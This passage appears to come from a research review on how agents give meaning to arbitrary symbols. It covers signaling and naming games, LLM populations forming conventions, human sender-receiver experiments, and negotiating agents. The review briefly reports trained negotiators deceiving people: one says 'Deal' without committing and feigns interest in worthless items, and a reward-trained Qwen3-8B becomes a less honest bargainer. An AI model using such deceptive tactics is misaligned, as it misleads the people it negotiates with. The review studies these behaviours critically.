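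After 10,000 games, pairs of agents always chose the right act. In about 40 percent of the 1,000 runs, both agents used the signals in the same way. In another 40 percent, they used them in opposite ways, so each agent used a signal one way as a sender and the opposite way as a receiver, and neither ever detected the mismatch. For example, the first agent sends "zib" for red, and the second responds with the act that suits red. When they switch roles, the second sends "zib" for green, and the first responds with the act that suits green.

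A third agent that plays with both makes this impossible. The first two agents have to interpret the third's signals in the same way, or the third would need a different code for each. By the same reasoning, every other pair of listeners has to agree, so all three interpret signals alike. Each agent must then also send signals in the way the others interpret them, which leaves only one code. (This assumes that they have no signals to spare and can't recognize each other.)

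The simulations fit the argument. In groups of three where every agent played every other, the agents came to interpret signals the same way 98 percent of the time. After a newcomer joined, their reward returned to 0.99. When a newcomer joined a pair that had trained alone, the average reward was only 0.80 after another 10,000 games.

The most relevant case for Cao and colleagues' community is a group of three in which two agents never meet and, like the fixed agent's partners, have only a third agent in common. The group earned a reward of 0.99, but the receiver did what the sender would have done only half the time. When the researchers let all three meet, the reward was lower, at only 0.71 by the end.

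When signals are scarce, two agents with a common listener are still under some pressure to use the same ones. In a version with four agents in two groups, the signals of agents that had never met but had the same partners matched 86 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent across the whole population. Bargaining partners can choose from over a million strings, so they are not under this pressure.

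Neural networks seem to behave similarly in cooperative games. Lazaridou and Baroni describe work by Laura Graesser, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela in which adding a third agent was enough to turn two private codes into a shared one. When the three researchers brought two communities of similar size into contact, the communities developed a mixed code that was simpler than either original.

### The naming game

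Much larger groups can agree on a word in the naming game, which Luc Steels introduced in 1995. The best-known simplified version comes from Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. A population needs a name for an object. Each agent has a list of the names it has heard, which is empty at the start. The agents then repeat these steps:

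1. The computer picks two agents at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker says a word chosen at random from its list. If the list is empty, it invents a new word.
3. If the hearer doesn't have the word, the game is a failure and the hearer adds the word to its list.
4. If the hearer has the word, the game is a success and both agents delete every other word from their lists.

Here is a possible run with five agents:

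| Game | Speaker → hearer | Word | Result | Lists that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 | wabo (new) | Failure | 1: wabo; 2: wabo |
| 2 | 3 → 4 | fim (new) | Failure | 3: fim; 4: fim |
| 3 | 4 → 5 | fim | Failure | 5: fim |
| 4 | 2 → 3 | wabo | Failure | 3: fim, wabo |
| 5 | 3 → 1 | wabo | Success | 3: wabo |
| 6 | 1 → 4 | wabo | Failure | 4: fim, wabo |
| 7 | 4 → 2 | wabo | Success | 4: wabo |
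| 8 | 3 → 5 | wabo | Failure | 5: fim, wabo |
| 9 | 5 → 4 | wabo | Success | 5: wabo |

After game 3, "fim" was ahead by three agents to two, but "wabo" won. If agent 3 had happened to say "fim" in game 5, agent 1 would have added it to its list, and "fim" might have won instead.

Baronchelli and colleagues prove that the population always agrees eventually. From any state, there is some chance that one agent will speak twice in a row to each of the others, using the same word every time. A hearer that lacks the word learns it the first time, and the second time the game succeeds and the hearer deletes all its other words. However unlikely this sequence is, the chance that the population has still not agreed shrinks toward zero as play continues.

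In practice, agreement comes sooner and rather suddenly. For a long time, most games fail and there is about one competing word for every two agents. Then one word replaces the others. The number of games needed to reach agreement grows roughly as the population size to the power of 1.5, so doubling the population requires about 2.8 times as many games.

The fact that Cao and colleagues' partners never met doesn't fully explain why they didn't converge on a common code. In the naming game, agents that play only with one central agent would still end up with the same word, since the proof holds even if the central agent does the talking. The crucial difference is step 4, which makes the central agent drop its synonyms whenever a game succeeds, whereas A could keep a separate code for every partner. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes a variant that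 confirms the importance of this step. If agents are unlikely enough to delete the other words after a success, two or more words survive indefinitely.

The game also assumes that both agents want to understand each other and can find out whether they did. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls, 2019) describes such a game with robots that name colored toy monsters. One robot says a word such as "fusemo", and the other points to the monster it thinks the word refers to. The speaker nods if that is right and otherwise points to the right monster, so the hearer learns what the word meant even after a wrong guess. A bargaining agent cannot point to its own values, and a self-interested one might prefer to misrepresent them.

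The simplified version also doesn't show that a symbol can carry information. It has only one object, so once everyone agrees on "wabo", an agent learns nothing from hearing the word. Baronchelli and colleagues assume that no two objects ever get the same name, so they argue that a game with several objects would behave like separate one-object games. The bargaining networks had only 11 symbols, and nothing stopped them from using the same symbol for two things.

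### Populations of language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) replaced these simple agents with language models. Each population was 24 copies of one model. In each game, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of the same ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed its last five games, with both players' letters and the points. The prompt described a game between two players and didn't mention a larger group.

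The researchers tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every population settled on one letter. Populations of every model except Llama 2, the oldest, did so by round 15, with rounds scaled to population size. In further tests with Llama 3, populations of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did agents choosing from all 26 letters.

An incentive to match may be important for reaching agreement across a group. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites a study by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which language models agreed on arbitrary choices only in groups below a certain size, which depended on the model. Flint Ashery and colleagues note that the agents in that study had no incentive to agree.

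The choice of letter was less arbitrary than a convention is supposed to be. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 picked M in 5,079 of 10,000 first moves, which is consistent with an even chance of either letter. Yet all 40 of its populations settled on M. The bias came from how the model responded to past games. After two mismatches in which its latest partner had played M, an agent chose M 85 percent of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Such asymmetries accumulate as agents play each other. The evidence of bias is weaker for Claude, whose populations settled on M in 26 runs and Q in 14, which could be chance.

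*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a follow-up with simulated agents that copied the models' choice probabilities. Above a certain population size, every population that agreed chose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. The paper argues that agreement above the threshold isn't a norm, because repeated runs can't produce agreement on a different word. Lewis's account of convention raises a similar doubt, since it requires that the group could have settled on something else.

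*Overturning a convention* takes a minority that refuses to follow it. Flint Ashery and colleagues started with populations in which every agent remembered only one letter, then added committed agents that always played the other. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that converted the rest:

| Model | Population | To replace M with Q | To replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
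| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 | 11 |

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from zero to two-thirds, compared with about a quarter in an experiment with people that the researchers cite. With smaller shares, the populations stayed in a mixed state. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, so a convention that everyone follows isn't necessarily stable.

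Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might recognize the game from their training data and reproduce its known result. They also considered it trivial that agents repeat a letter that has just worked. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that repetition alone would hinder agreement, because different pairs succeed with different letters at first. When they asked the models whom they were playing, every answer was a single opponent. They added that a model following a memorized script would not have switched to a committed minority's letter.

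These are good replies to the charge of memorization, but the agents were identical copies rewarded for matching, which made agreement easier than it would be among agents that had learned separately. Vera (2026) found something comparable in *Lexical Consensus*, where agents learned nonsense words such as "slithy" for kinds of image. The agents converged on a shared vocabulary, but a comparison without feedback between them showed that most of the stability came from the image-processing network they had in common.

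The letters in Flint Ashery and colleagues' game also don't refer to anything. An agent that plays M isn't reporting a fact that its partner can't see, so the experiment shows how a group can agree on a signal, but not how the signal could come to mean "I value peppers".

### Play with strangers

Agents trained without a variety of partners usually fail with new ones, as Chauhan and Bera's separately trained robots did, because each pair has memorized its own code. Two pairs are unlikely to learn the same code by chance. Even the small cooperative teaching game that Cope and Schoots used, with five symbols and three observations, allows 60 codes that give each observation a different symbol. Two agents that each learned one of these codes at random would have a 1 in 60 chance of matching.

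Their two remedies were to shuffle the symbols between training games and to replace some of the teacher's symbols during the lesson. Both made agents nearly perfect with strangers, but the amount of randomness mattered. Shuffling only two of the five symbols helped a little, and the results varied widely. Replacing 30 percent of the teacher's symbols worked best. When all of them were replaced, accuracy was only 49 percent, because the teacher no longer had to learn to use different symbols for different observations.

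The two methods also produced different teachers. With shuffling, the teacher could keep using one fixed code and leave the student to adapt. These teachers couldn't follow a random code at all when Cope and Schoots imposed one on them. Teachers trained with 30 percent replacement scored 0.85 out of 1 on the same test. But replacement needed extra training signals that rewarded agents for keeping to the code from the lesson, whereas shuffling needed only the reward for a correct answer.

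The other approach is to vary the partners. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, report that earlier training in populations helped agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners only when the language was simple. They attribute this limit to fixed populations, so they add agents to theirs as training proceeds. In two cooperative guessing games, their agents did better than earlier ones with both familiar partners and people. Cope and Schoots expect that training with many partners could achieve much the same as their own method, but theirs has the advantage of needing only two networks.

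Cao and colleagues also varied the partners, but they tested the fixed agent only with partners from its own community, so we don't know how it would have bargained with a stranger. Shuffling the symbols would not have helped their networks, which see only the partner's latest string and so can't remember a lesson from earlier in the game. Cope and Schoots's lessons work because teacher and student see the same thing while the teacher names it. With a memory, one bargaining agent could teach another a word for "five cherries" in this way, because both see the pool, but not a word for "I value cherries", because its partner never sees its values.

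## People who must signal with meaningless symbols

Two decades before the fruit game, the economists Blume, DeJong and colleagues (1998) put people in a similar position in *Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Meaning of Messages in Sender-Receiver Games*. They gave participants messages with no agreed meaning and paid them when the receiver's choice fit a fact that only the sender knew. They later repeated the experiment with senders and receivers whose interests partly conflicted. As in the circle game, nobody makes offers or divides anything, so these experiments test whether people can build a code, but not whether they would use one to bargain.

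### Starting without a code

Each group had six senders and six receivers, who kept their roles for 20 rounds. In every round the computer paired them at random and showed each sender one of two equally likely states. The sender chose message A or B, and the receiver, who saw only the message, chose one of two acts. The right act gave both of them a 70 percent chance of winning a dollar, and the wrong act gave them nothing. Everyone could also see the states senders had faced in earlier rounds and the messages they had sent.

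A and B are not entirely free of meaning, because people might assume that A goes with whatever comes first. Blume, Lai and Lim explain in their 2017 survey, *Strategic Information Transmission*, that the payoffs dealt with this by making act 2 right in state 1 and act 1 right in state 2. A sender who took A to mean "state 1" would therefore confuse a receiver who took it to mean "choose act 1".

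In the first round, 48 percent of pairs got the right act, about what guessing would achieve. The figure rose to 65 percent in round 5, 74 percent in round 10, 88 percent in round 15 and 95 percent in round 20. By then, 11 of the 15 groups were perfect. Since the receivers had no other information about the state, the messages must have acquired a meaning.

In a stricter version, the experimenters gave each participant a private set of labels, so one person's A could be another's B and the labels themselves could not help. The three groups that played this version started with no communication, and every pair succeeded in the final round.

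The groups improved gradually, and for many rounds their code worked only some of the time. They could have learned faster. Everyone saw the same history, so senders in state 1 could have copied the message that earlier senders had used most often in that state, leaving the other message for state 2.

When Blume and colleagues withheld the shared history, groups made no consistent progress in 20 rounds. Bruner, O'Connor, Rubin and Huttegger, whose experiment Blume, Lai and Lim also describe, showed participants only what happened in their own pair but let them play for longer. With two equally likely states, about 80 percent of pairs succeeded by round 60. In harder versions, only three of ten sessions reached a full code for three states, and four of eight did for two states when one was much more likely than the other. A third state and unequal probabilities also cause trouble in the evolutionary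 models Skyrms describes.

Even people who want the same thing and always have the same partner may fail to agree on a code. In *The emergence of simple languages in an experimental coordination game*, Selten and Warglien (2007) had 152 people play in fixed pairs for 60 rounds. Both members of a pair saw the same geometric figures and privately assigned a string of letters to each. The computer then picked one figure and one person as the sender. If both had given that figure the same string, each earned 10 points, and the sender paid a small charge for every letter. At the end, 28 of 57 pairs with plenty of letters had a common code, compared with 5 of 19 pairs with only two or three letters.

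Pairs agreed more often when one person made most of the changes. If both people respond to a mismatch by adopting the other's string, they only swap strings and still disagree. The bargaining networks have no built-in division between one that changes and one that stays the same, because both change after every batch of games.

Selten and Warglien also found that codes with reusable parts, such as one letter for each shape and another for each color, helped when the figures were new. In a session where 36 new figures each appeared only once, the five pairs with such a code averaged 635 points and the other twelve averaged 211. The fruit game also keeps presenting new combinations of pool and values, so such a code should be useful there too.

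### When the sender would rather not be understood

In one variation on their 1998 game, Blume and colleagues gave senders a reason to avoid a code that fully revealed the state. A game in Blume, Lai and Lim's survey shows how this can work. If the receiver learns the state and acts on it, the sender gets 1 and the receiver gets 3. If the receiver doesn't learn the state and picks a safe act, both get 2, so the sender is better off if the messages never gain a meaning.

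Full communication became less common in such games, but some groups still ended with it. This can happen when there are only two messages and receivers already understand both. A sender who dislikes being understood has no message that means "no comment", and sending the wrong one leads to the wrong act, which has no payoff. The sender therefore can't abandon the code alone. In the masking test on bargaining networks, by contrast, agent A could always hide its proposal.

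The same four researchers examined conflict more systematically in *Evolution of communication with partial common interest* (2001). They again used groups of six senders and six receivers, now with three states and five acts. Everyone first played 20 rounds of a game without conflict, then 40 rounds of one of three games that differed in their degree of conflict. Some groups had meaningless messages, while others could send the numbers 1 to 5, which matched the labels on the receiver's acts and so worked as requests.

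Blume and colleagues predicted which code would develop by looking for the finest grouping of states that senders would not want to undermine. In each state, the sender must prefer the acts that suit the group containing that state to those that suit another group. For all three games with conflict, they therefore predicted that state 3 would get its own message and that messages would not reliably distinguish state 1 from state 2.

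Blume, Lai and Lim give a simplified version of the game with the most conflict. It omits state 3, which senders were content to reveal and had no reason to fake. The sender's payoff comes first, and the two states are equally likely:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Safe act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| State 2 | 1, 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

These payoffs favor using the same message for both states. If senders used a different message for each, the receiver would answer the message for state 2 with act 2. In state 2, the sender would therefore lose a point by sending that message and gain a point by sending the message for state 1. With a shared message, the receiver expects 1.5 from either act 1 or act 2 and 2 from the safe act, so it chooses the safe act and both get 2, which is the only equilibrium outcome.

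The results fit the prediction fairly well. In all three games, senders tended to distinguish state 3 from the other two, whether or not the messages had a meaning at the start, although the distinction was cleaner when they did. In a 1997 draft of the paper, Blume and colleagues report that without a common language, communication was less likely to develop, and developed more slowly when it did.

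Conflicting interests made the code less precise without destroying it, much as Crawford and Sobel's theory would suggest. But participants had already played 20 rounds in which everyone gained from a code, and they may have carried some of it into the later game. The results are therefore better evidence that a code can survive conflict than that one can begin under it. Bargaining networks trained only on the fruit game have no such earlier rounds in which to develop a code.

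Behavior in the game with the most conflict also departed from equilibrium when the messages had meanings. In the last five rounds, senders in state 1 always got act 1. Senders in state 2 sometimes imitated them and sometimes asked openly for the act they liked best, which revealed their state. In the simplified table, a receiver who gets such a request should choose act 2 and earn 3. Receivers often granted such requests anyway, which Blume and colleagues call "sucker behavior".

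The table suggests why this could last. Receivers gain by granting a request for act 1 as long as fewer than half of the senders in state 2 imitate state 1. A sender does better by openly requesting the safe act than by imitating state 1 if more than two-thirds of receivers comply. So the senders' partial honesty was reasonable given the receivers' generosity, and only the receivers who granted the open requests gave up money.

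### Words that identify allies

Competition can also affect what people use a vocabulary for. In *Cooperation, social selection, and language change*, Roberts (2010) had people trade resources while typing messages in an artificial "alien language" whose words had assigned meanings from the start. In one condition, everyone worked together. In another, Roberts divided the players into teams, and they benefited from giving resources away only if a teammate received them. The players were anonymous and had to work out from the messages who was on their side.

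The language split into dialects only when players were in competing teams and dealt with their teammates often enough. Competition gave players a reason to mark their identity, and they needed repeated contact to pick up the variants their team was using.

Such a variant resembles Robson's secret handshake, except that it develops within words that already mean something. A word can refer to a resource while its form reveals the speaker's team. Testing only whether the word still predicted the resource would miss this second function, and someone who noticed that two teams wrote the word differently might wrongly conclude that its meaning had changed. Revealing a team could matter in Cao and colleagues' mixed community, where an agent had reason to find out which partners were prosocial. It matters less for an isolated pair, which has no allies to identify.

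### What people bring to the game

A group of people can build a two-word code in 20 rounds, while Cao and colleagues trained their networks on 64 million games of a very different task. Meidinger (2018), in *Cooperation and evolution of meaning in senders-receivers games*, put simulated learners into the 1998 game itself. Some learned only from the rewards they received. Others also gave half weight to rewards they could tell a different choice would have earned. A population counted as successful if it made no mistakes in its last 20 rounds.

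After 100 rounds, 53 percent of the populations that considered missed rewards had succeeded, compared with 4 percent of those that learned only from actual rewards. After 200 rounds, the figures were 98 and 18 percent. REINFORCE, which Cao and colleagues used, is closer to the less successful method because it too learns only from actual rewards.

The simulated learners look very slow beside the human groups, partly because the comparison favors the people. Meidinger's test requires 20 perfect rounds, whereas 11 of the 15 human groups were perfect in one round. The people could also see the whole group's history, while the simulated learners knew only their own games.

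*Expectations about a partner* give people another advantage. They know that the symbols are messages and that someone is trying to tell them something. For a new network, a symbol is just another input that may or may not be useful. People also have ideas about which code a partner will find obvious. Blume, Lai and Lim describe an experiment by De Jaegher, Rosenkranz and Weitzel in which one of two states was more likely than the other, and a sender could either send a single meaningless message or stay silent. The message could have stood for either state. When sending it cost a little, most play followed the cheaper code, in which the message stands for the rarer state and silence for the common one. People favored the same code, though less strongly, when the message was free. The private labels in the 1998 experiment removed hints of this kind from the symbols, but not the participants'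 habit of looking for them.

Memory helped people in a more limited way than Cao and colleagues had in mind when they suggested repeated play. Participants in the 1998 game could learn the code by remembering how others had used A and B, a history the bargaining networks lacked. But the computer changed their partners at random, which gave them little opportunity to punish a particular person for a misleading message. The importance of the participants' shared history therefore supports the idea that memory helps agents discover meanings, but offers little evidence about whether it keeps them honest.

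*A sense of fairness* is harder to isolate. In the 2001 game with ready-made meanings, some senders at first recommended the act that was best for the receiver, even though it was worse for themselves. By the end of 40 rounds, almost all of them were asking for what they wanted or imitating another state to avoid being identified. Other experiments with meaningful messages also find that senders are more truthful, and receivers more trusting, than equilibrium predicts. This may reflect fairness or a dislike of lying, but Blume, Lai and Lim point out that limited strategic reasoning could produce the same pattern.

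This uncertainty limits what we can infer from the experiments about self-interested networks. An experimenter can pay a participant only for that person's own result, but can't stop the participant from caring about the other person. In Cao and colleagues' formula, β is the weight an agent puts on the other agent's share. It is exactly 0 for a self-interested network and unknown for a person. The human results therefore show that symbols can acquire meaning when people's payments partly conflict, but not that this would happen between agents with no concern for each other.

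Experiments in ordinary language are an even weaker guide, because the participants understand each other from the beginning. Valley, Thompson, Gibbons and Bazerman let buyers and sellers with private values talk before trading, and the traders achieved more of the possible gains than any equilibrium allows. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* found that free text made outcomes more efficient than numerical messages did, and that senders gained more from it than receivers did.

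Meidinger examines a game in which two players earn something only if they coordinate on one of two outcomes, each of which pays one player 600 and the other 200. The bargaining agents face a similar conflict over the strawberry when both have to name the same division. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues, 59 percent of human pairs failed to coordinate without communication. When one player could announce a choice in terms both understood, 95 percent of pairs reached the outcome that player preferred.

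Meidinger gave simulated learners the same game with two meaningless messages. Nearly all the populations whose learners considered missed rewards learned to coordinate within 60 rounds, but in about half of these the receivers ignored the messages, and being the sender brought no clear advantage. In the rest, senders who insisted on their preferred outcome used one message, those who gave way used the other, and receivers understood both. The senders who gave way could have earned more by switching to the insistent senders' message, but they had not learned how receivers would respond to it. After 40 rounds, 92 percent of populations without messages had settled down, compared with 68 percent of those with messages.

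None of these experiments had people bargain over several goods using symbols that started without meaning. Having people play the fruit game under the original rule, which hides proposals, would help separate the effect of the rules from the limits of the networks. If one person still ended up with nearly all the fruit, better learning alone would be unlikely to make the symbols useful. If the players shared the fruit, the experimenters would still need to check whether the players had built a code or had simply been fair.

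## Language models that invent codes or bargain in ordinary words

Like people, language models start a game with some knowledge of how messages work, which they learned from human writing, and a researcher can explain the rules to them in English. To test whether they can give meaning to symbols, a researcher must therefore limit them to arbitrary tokens. Experiments that let them use ordinary words test whether a shared language is enough for two agents to reach a deal and stick to it.

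### Codes built from arbitrary tokens

In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, play a version of Lewis's signaling game for 200 rounds. Each of the game's eight objects is red or blue, a circle or a square, and small or large. In every round both agents see the same four objects, but only the sender sees which one is the target. Instead of using words, the sender writes two or three letters, such as A B A, from a small alphabet. The receiver guesses the target, and then both agents learn the answer. A blind guess is right 25 percent of the time.

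The models' internal settings stayed fixed, so the agents could learn only from what was in their prompts. Each prompt listed the last 20 rounds. Talebirad and colleagues then compared five kinds of memory, with 27 possible messages and three runs of each:

| Memory in addition to the last 20 rounds | Correct guesses in the last 50 rounds | Objects that shared their usual message with another object |
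|---|---|---|
| Public table of pairings that had worked | 83% | 25% |
| None | 66% | 75% |
| Private notebook, rewritten every round | 65% | 25% |
| Private list of ten entries | 53% | 63% |
| The same list plus a general note | 46% | 46% |

All five groups did much better than guessing, so the letters had acquired some meaning through use. The public table helped most, but the game's program compiled it and showed the same version to both agents, so they didn't have to agree on meanings entirely by themselves. The private lists were worse than no extra memory because outdated and contradictory entries piled up. The general note was supposed to hold rules about the code as a whole, but by round 30 it had turned into reminders of instructions already in the prompt.

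A code can still work fairly well in this game when objects share messages. Suppose the sender names only color and shape, so the small and large versions of an object get the same message. In three rounds out of seven, the other version of the target is also among the four candidates, and the receiver has to guess between the two. In all other rounds, it can identify the target. It would be right 79 percent of the time with only four messages. This helps explain how agents without extra memory got 66 percent right although most of their messages were ambiguous.

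The number of available messages mattered too. Two letters in three positions make exactly eight messages, one for each object, and allow a code with one position each for color, shape and size. The agents rarely came close to such a code. They averaged 54 percent accuracy over eight runs, with or without a notebook. Some runs were fairly successful, while others never recovered from a bad start. If the sender gives two objects the same message early on, it can fix this only by moving one of them to the single unused message, and the receiver has to realize what has happened. With 25 messages, many are left unused. Agents with a notebook were then right 87 percent of the time and agents without one 75 percent.

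Talebirad and colleagues conclude that memory matters more than the number of possible messages, but the evidence for this is thin. The notebook made no difference with 27 possible messages, and agents using it scored 65 percent, 22 points lower than with 25. Message length seems a likelier explanation for that gap than two extra messages, since the 27 messages had three letters each and the 25 had only two, which gave the agents less to coordinate. Most of the other settings had just one run.

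Most agents ended up pairing whole messages with whole objects, as in a phrasebook. Codes with reusable parts were rare. In the clearest case, the sender's notebook assigned A to red, C to blue, D to circle, E to square and B to small, with a reminder to mention size only when necessary. A red circle would be A D. The receiver never wrote down these rules. It kept a list of whole messages and still guessed right 88 percent of the time, so two agents can use a code successfully while recording it in quite different ways.

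The codes were not very stable. With 27 messages, agents with a notebook got 77 percent right in rounds 101 to 150 and then fell to 65 percent. The notebooks suggest that senders kept reassigning old messages to new objects, even though they had notes to read, so what the receiver had learned no longer helped.

These agents also had help that the bargaining networks did not. The prompt included instructions for the sender to use the same code for the same object and different codes for different objects, and for the receiver to learn the code from earlier rounds. In the fruit game, nobody tells the agents that the symbols are worth using, and they never learn their partners' true values. The experiment shows that language models can build a code when someone tells them to and corrects them after every attempt.

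Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, go further and have models design whole notations. They show a model some solved problems and ask it to invent a symbolic language that would use fewer tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. They test these notations on new problems, keep the ones that lead to short, correct answers, and ask for improved versions. Using invented notation, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 86.8 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems with an average of 257 tokens, compared with 87.2 percent and 878 tokens for ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

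This procedure does not start from meaningless symbols. Each notation comes with a written card of 500 to 2,000 tokens that explains its symbols and rules to the models that use it. Pei and colleagues write that their method "does not create language from an empty prior", because the models have already absorbed human language, mathematical notation and common abbreviations. The notations that survive selection drop the connecting prose and keep things like variable names, markers for subgoals and short operators. Similarly, Talebirad and colleagues' agents only had to attach arbitrary letters to a set of distinctions they already had, such as "red", "circle" and "small".

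These tasks are all cooperative. Talebirad and colleagues' sender and receiver succeed or fail together, and Pei and colleagues' models are trying to solve the same problem. The naming games that language models have played are also cooperative. *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses pictures of alien creatures and rocks. There appears to be no published experiment in which language models bargain over goods with tokens that start out meaningless.

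The closest experiment removes messages altogether. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers and sellers in a simulated supply chain normally send each other text along with numerical offers. The researchers ran the games again with only the offers and the decisions to accept or reject. Removing the text made no detectable difference to the buyer's share for five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The differences in how each company's models divided the gains also persisted.

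In Cao and colleagues' comparison, symbols added nothing once self-interested agents could see each other's proposals. The symbols' lack of meaning may not be the reason. If messages in fluent English can also leave the division unchanged when agents can make binding offers, then even a code that both agents understood might have made little difference in the fruit game. This is only a suggestion, because the two games differ so much.

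The missing experiment would be worth doing because it could show whether silence comes from a lack of ability or from self-interest. A pair of language models could first play a cooperative game with arbitrary tokens, to show that they can build a code. They could then play the fruit game with the same tokens but self-interested goals. If the code disappeared, a lack of ability would be a poor explanation. The tokens would have to be chosen carefully, since a language model might read 3 3 3 as a request for three of each fruit, and Flint Ashery and colleagues found that even the choice between Q and M was biased.

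### How reward pulls words away from English

Bargaining agents that start with human words can also stop using them with their usual meanings. This happened in the project from which Cao and colleagues took their game. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided books, hats and balls. Each person knew only what the items were worth to them, and the whole pool was worth 10 points to each person. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the conversations. It wrote fluent English but was too ready to compromise.

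They then let it practice against another copy and trained it on its own score with REINFORCE, the method Cao and colleagues would later use. When they updated both copies, the language diverged from human usage, because the rules reward the agents for understanding each other but not for using English. At the end of a conversation, each agent separately reports the deal they made, and both get nothing if the reports differ. If one agent began to say "hat" to ask for books and the other adjusted, neither would lose any points.

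Lewis and colleagues used two methods to keep an agent from drifting into a private code. First, they updated only that agent and kept its partner fixed as a model that imitates people. The partner can't adapt to a new code, so an agent that drifts too far gets no useful response. Second, after every four updates based on reward, they made one based on the human conversations.

The remedies worked fairly well by the researchers' own measure, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each point in a text. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. After the reward training, perplexity on people's messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues add that some of the increase may reflect different decisions about what to say, which needn't make the language worse.

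Yet the word "deal" lost part of its meaning. The strongest agent built by Lewis and colleagues, which also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation, would open a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counteroffer. In the human conversations, such messages usually ended the bargaining. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned this pattern and was using the words to get its offer accepted. "Deal" still helped predict what the listener would do, but it no longer committed the speaker to anything. People who talked to the agent found this frustrating. Perplexity would hardly change, because each message was still ordinary English.

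A different trick, pretending to want worthless items, could work only because the other player understood the request for them. In one printed conversation, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, while four books and a ball were worth nothing. The agent first asked for everything except the ball. When the other player refused, it gave up the books as well and kept both hats, for a full 10 points.

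The agent's toughness led to fewer deals with people. Only 57 percent of its conversations ended in a deal, compared with 77 percent for the plain imitator. When it did reach a deal, it averaged 8.0 points to the person's 7.1. If failed conversations count as zero, the two sides together averaged 8.8 points with the tougher agent and 10.5 with the imitator.

Training for reward has a similar effect on a much newer model, Qwen3-8B. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained it on its own gains from bargaining over a text channel, and it became a stronger but less honest negotiator. Training both sides together produced an aggressive style that favored the seller, rather than compromise, and left total welfare lower than before. The problem here is credibility, since a buyer may understand a seller's claim and still be better off ignoring it.

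The 2017 project is better known for false news reports that summer that Facebook had shut down an AI because it had invented a language. McKay (2017), in *Negotiating chatbots fool users, invent language, raise fears of AI*, collected some of the headlines, including "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". The Independent later explained that the researchers had not panicked. They wanted agents that could talk to people, and these had stopped doing so. For its fact-check, *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI after bots invent own language unfolded*, BOOM contacted Mark Wilson, whose article had started the story, and he agreed that Facebook had reprogrammed the agents to use English.

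The claim about a new language came from Facebook itself. Its announcement, *Deal or no deal training AI bots to negotiate*, said that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating" when both were updated. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, put it more plainly in a quotation in The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*, saying "There was no reward to sticking to English language." The paper mentions the divergence in a single sentence and reports no test of whether the altered words meant anything. The agents may have had a working code, or their messages may have become meaningless while they reached deals in some other way. Nobody published evidence that would settle the question, such as the effect of replacing one agent's words with words from another conversation.

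### Shared words and broken agreements

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yiheng Yao, Chelsea Zou and Robert Hawkins had pairs of language models bargain in English over shared resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each agent has three private projects that turn certain combinations of resources into points. One project might need five wood and one stone and earn 9 points each time the agent completes it. The agents send up to five messages each and then buy resources at the same time. If they ask for more of any resource than there is, both get nothing for that round. A game lasts four rounds.

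The researchers varied the conflict by comparing the best total a pair could reach with the sum of what each could earn alone. With no conflict the two are equal, and with strong conflict the best joint total is about half the sum. They ran 720 games with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, in every pairing. They also had each model play a smaller number of silent games against a copy of itself. Efficiency here means the pair's reward as a share of the best possible total:

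| Conflict | Efficiency without talk | Efficiency with talk |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| Moderate | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| None | 56.8% | 87.2% |

The messages were cheap talk, but they more than tripled the pair's reward under strong conflict. The agents had good reason to listen, because a pair that asked for too much got nothing. Silent pairs with strong conflict asked for too much in almost four rounds out of five. As in Noukhovitch and colleagues' version of the fruit game, even agents that wanted different things had a common interest in avoiding a clash.

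The remaining shortfall is harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues attribute it to the interaction because they used only problems that every model could solve alone when it saw both agents' projects. However, they told the agents to maximize their own rewards and then measured the total. Where interests conflict, a pair may fall short of the best total because the agents are bargaining for themselves. The games without conflict give clearer evidence, since both agents could have had their best results, and pairs that talked still missed about 13 percent of the possible reward.

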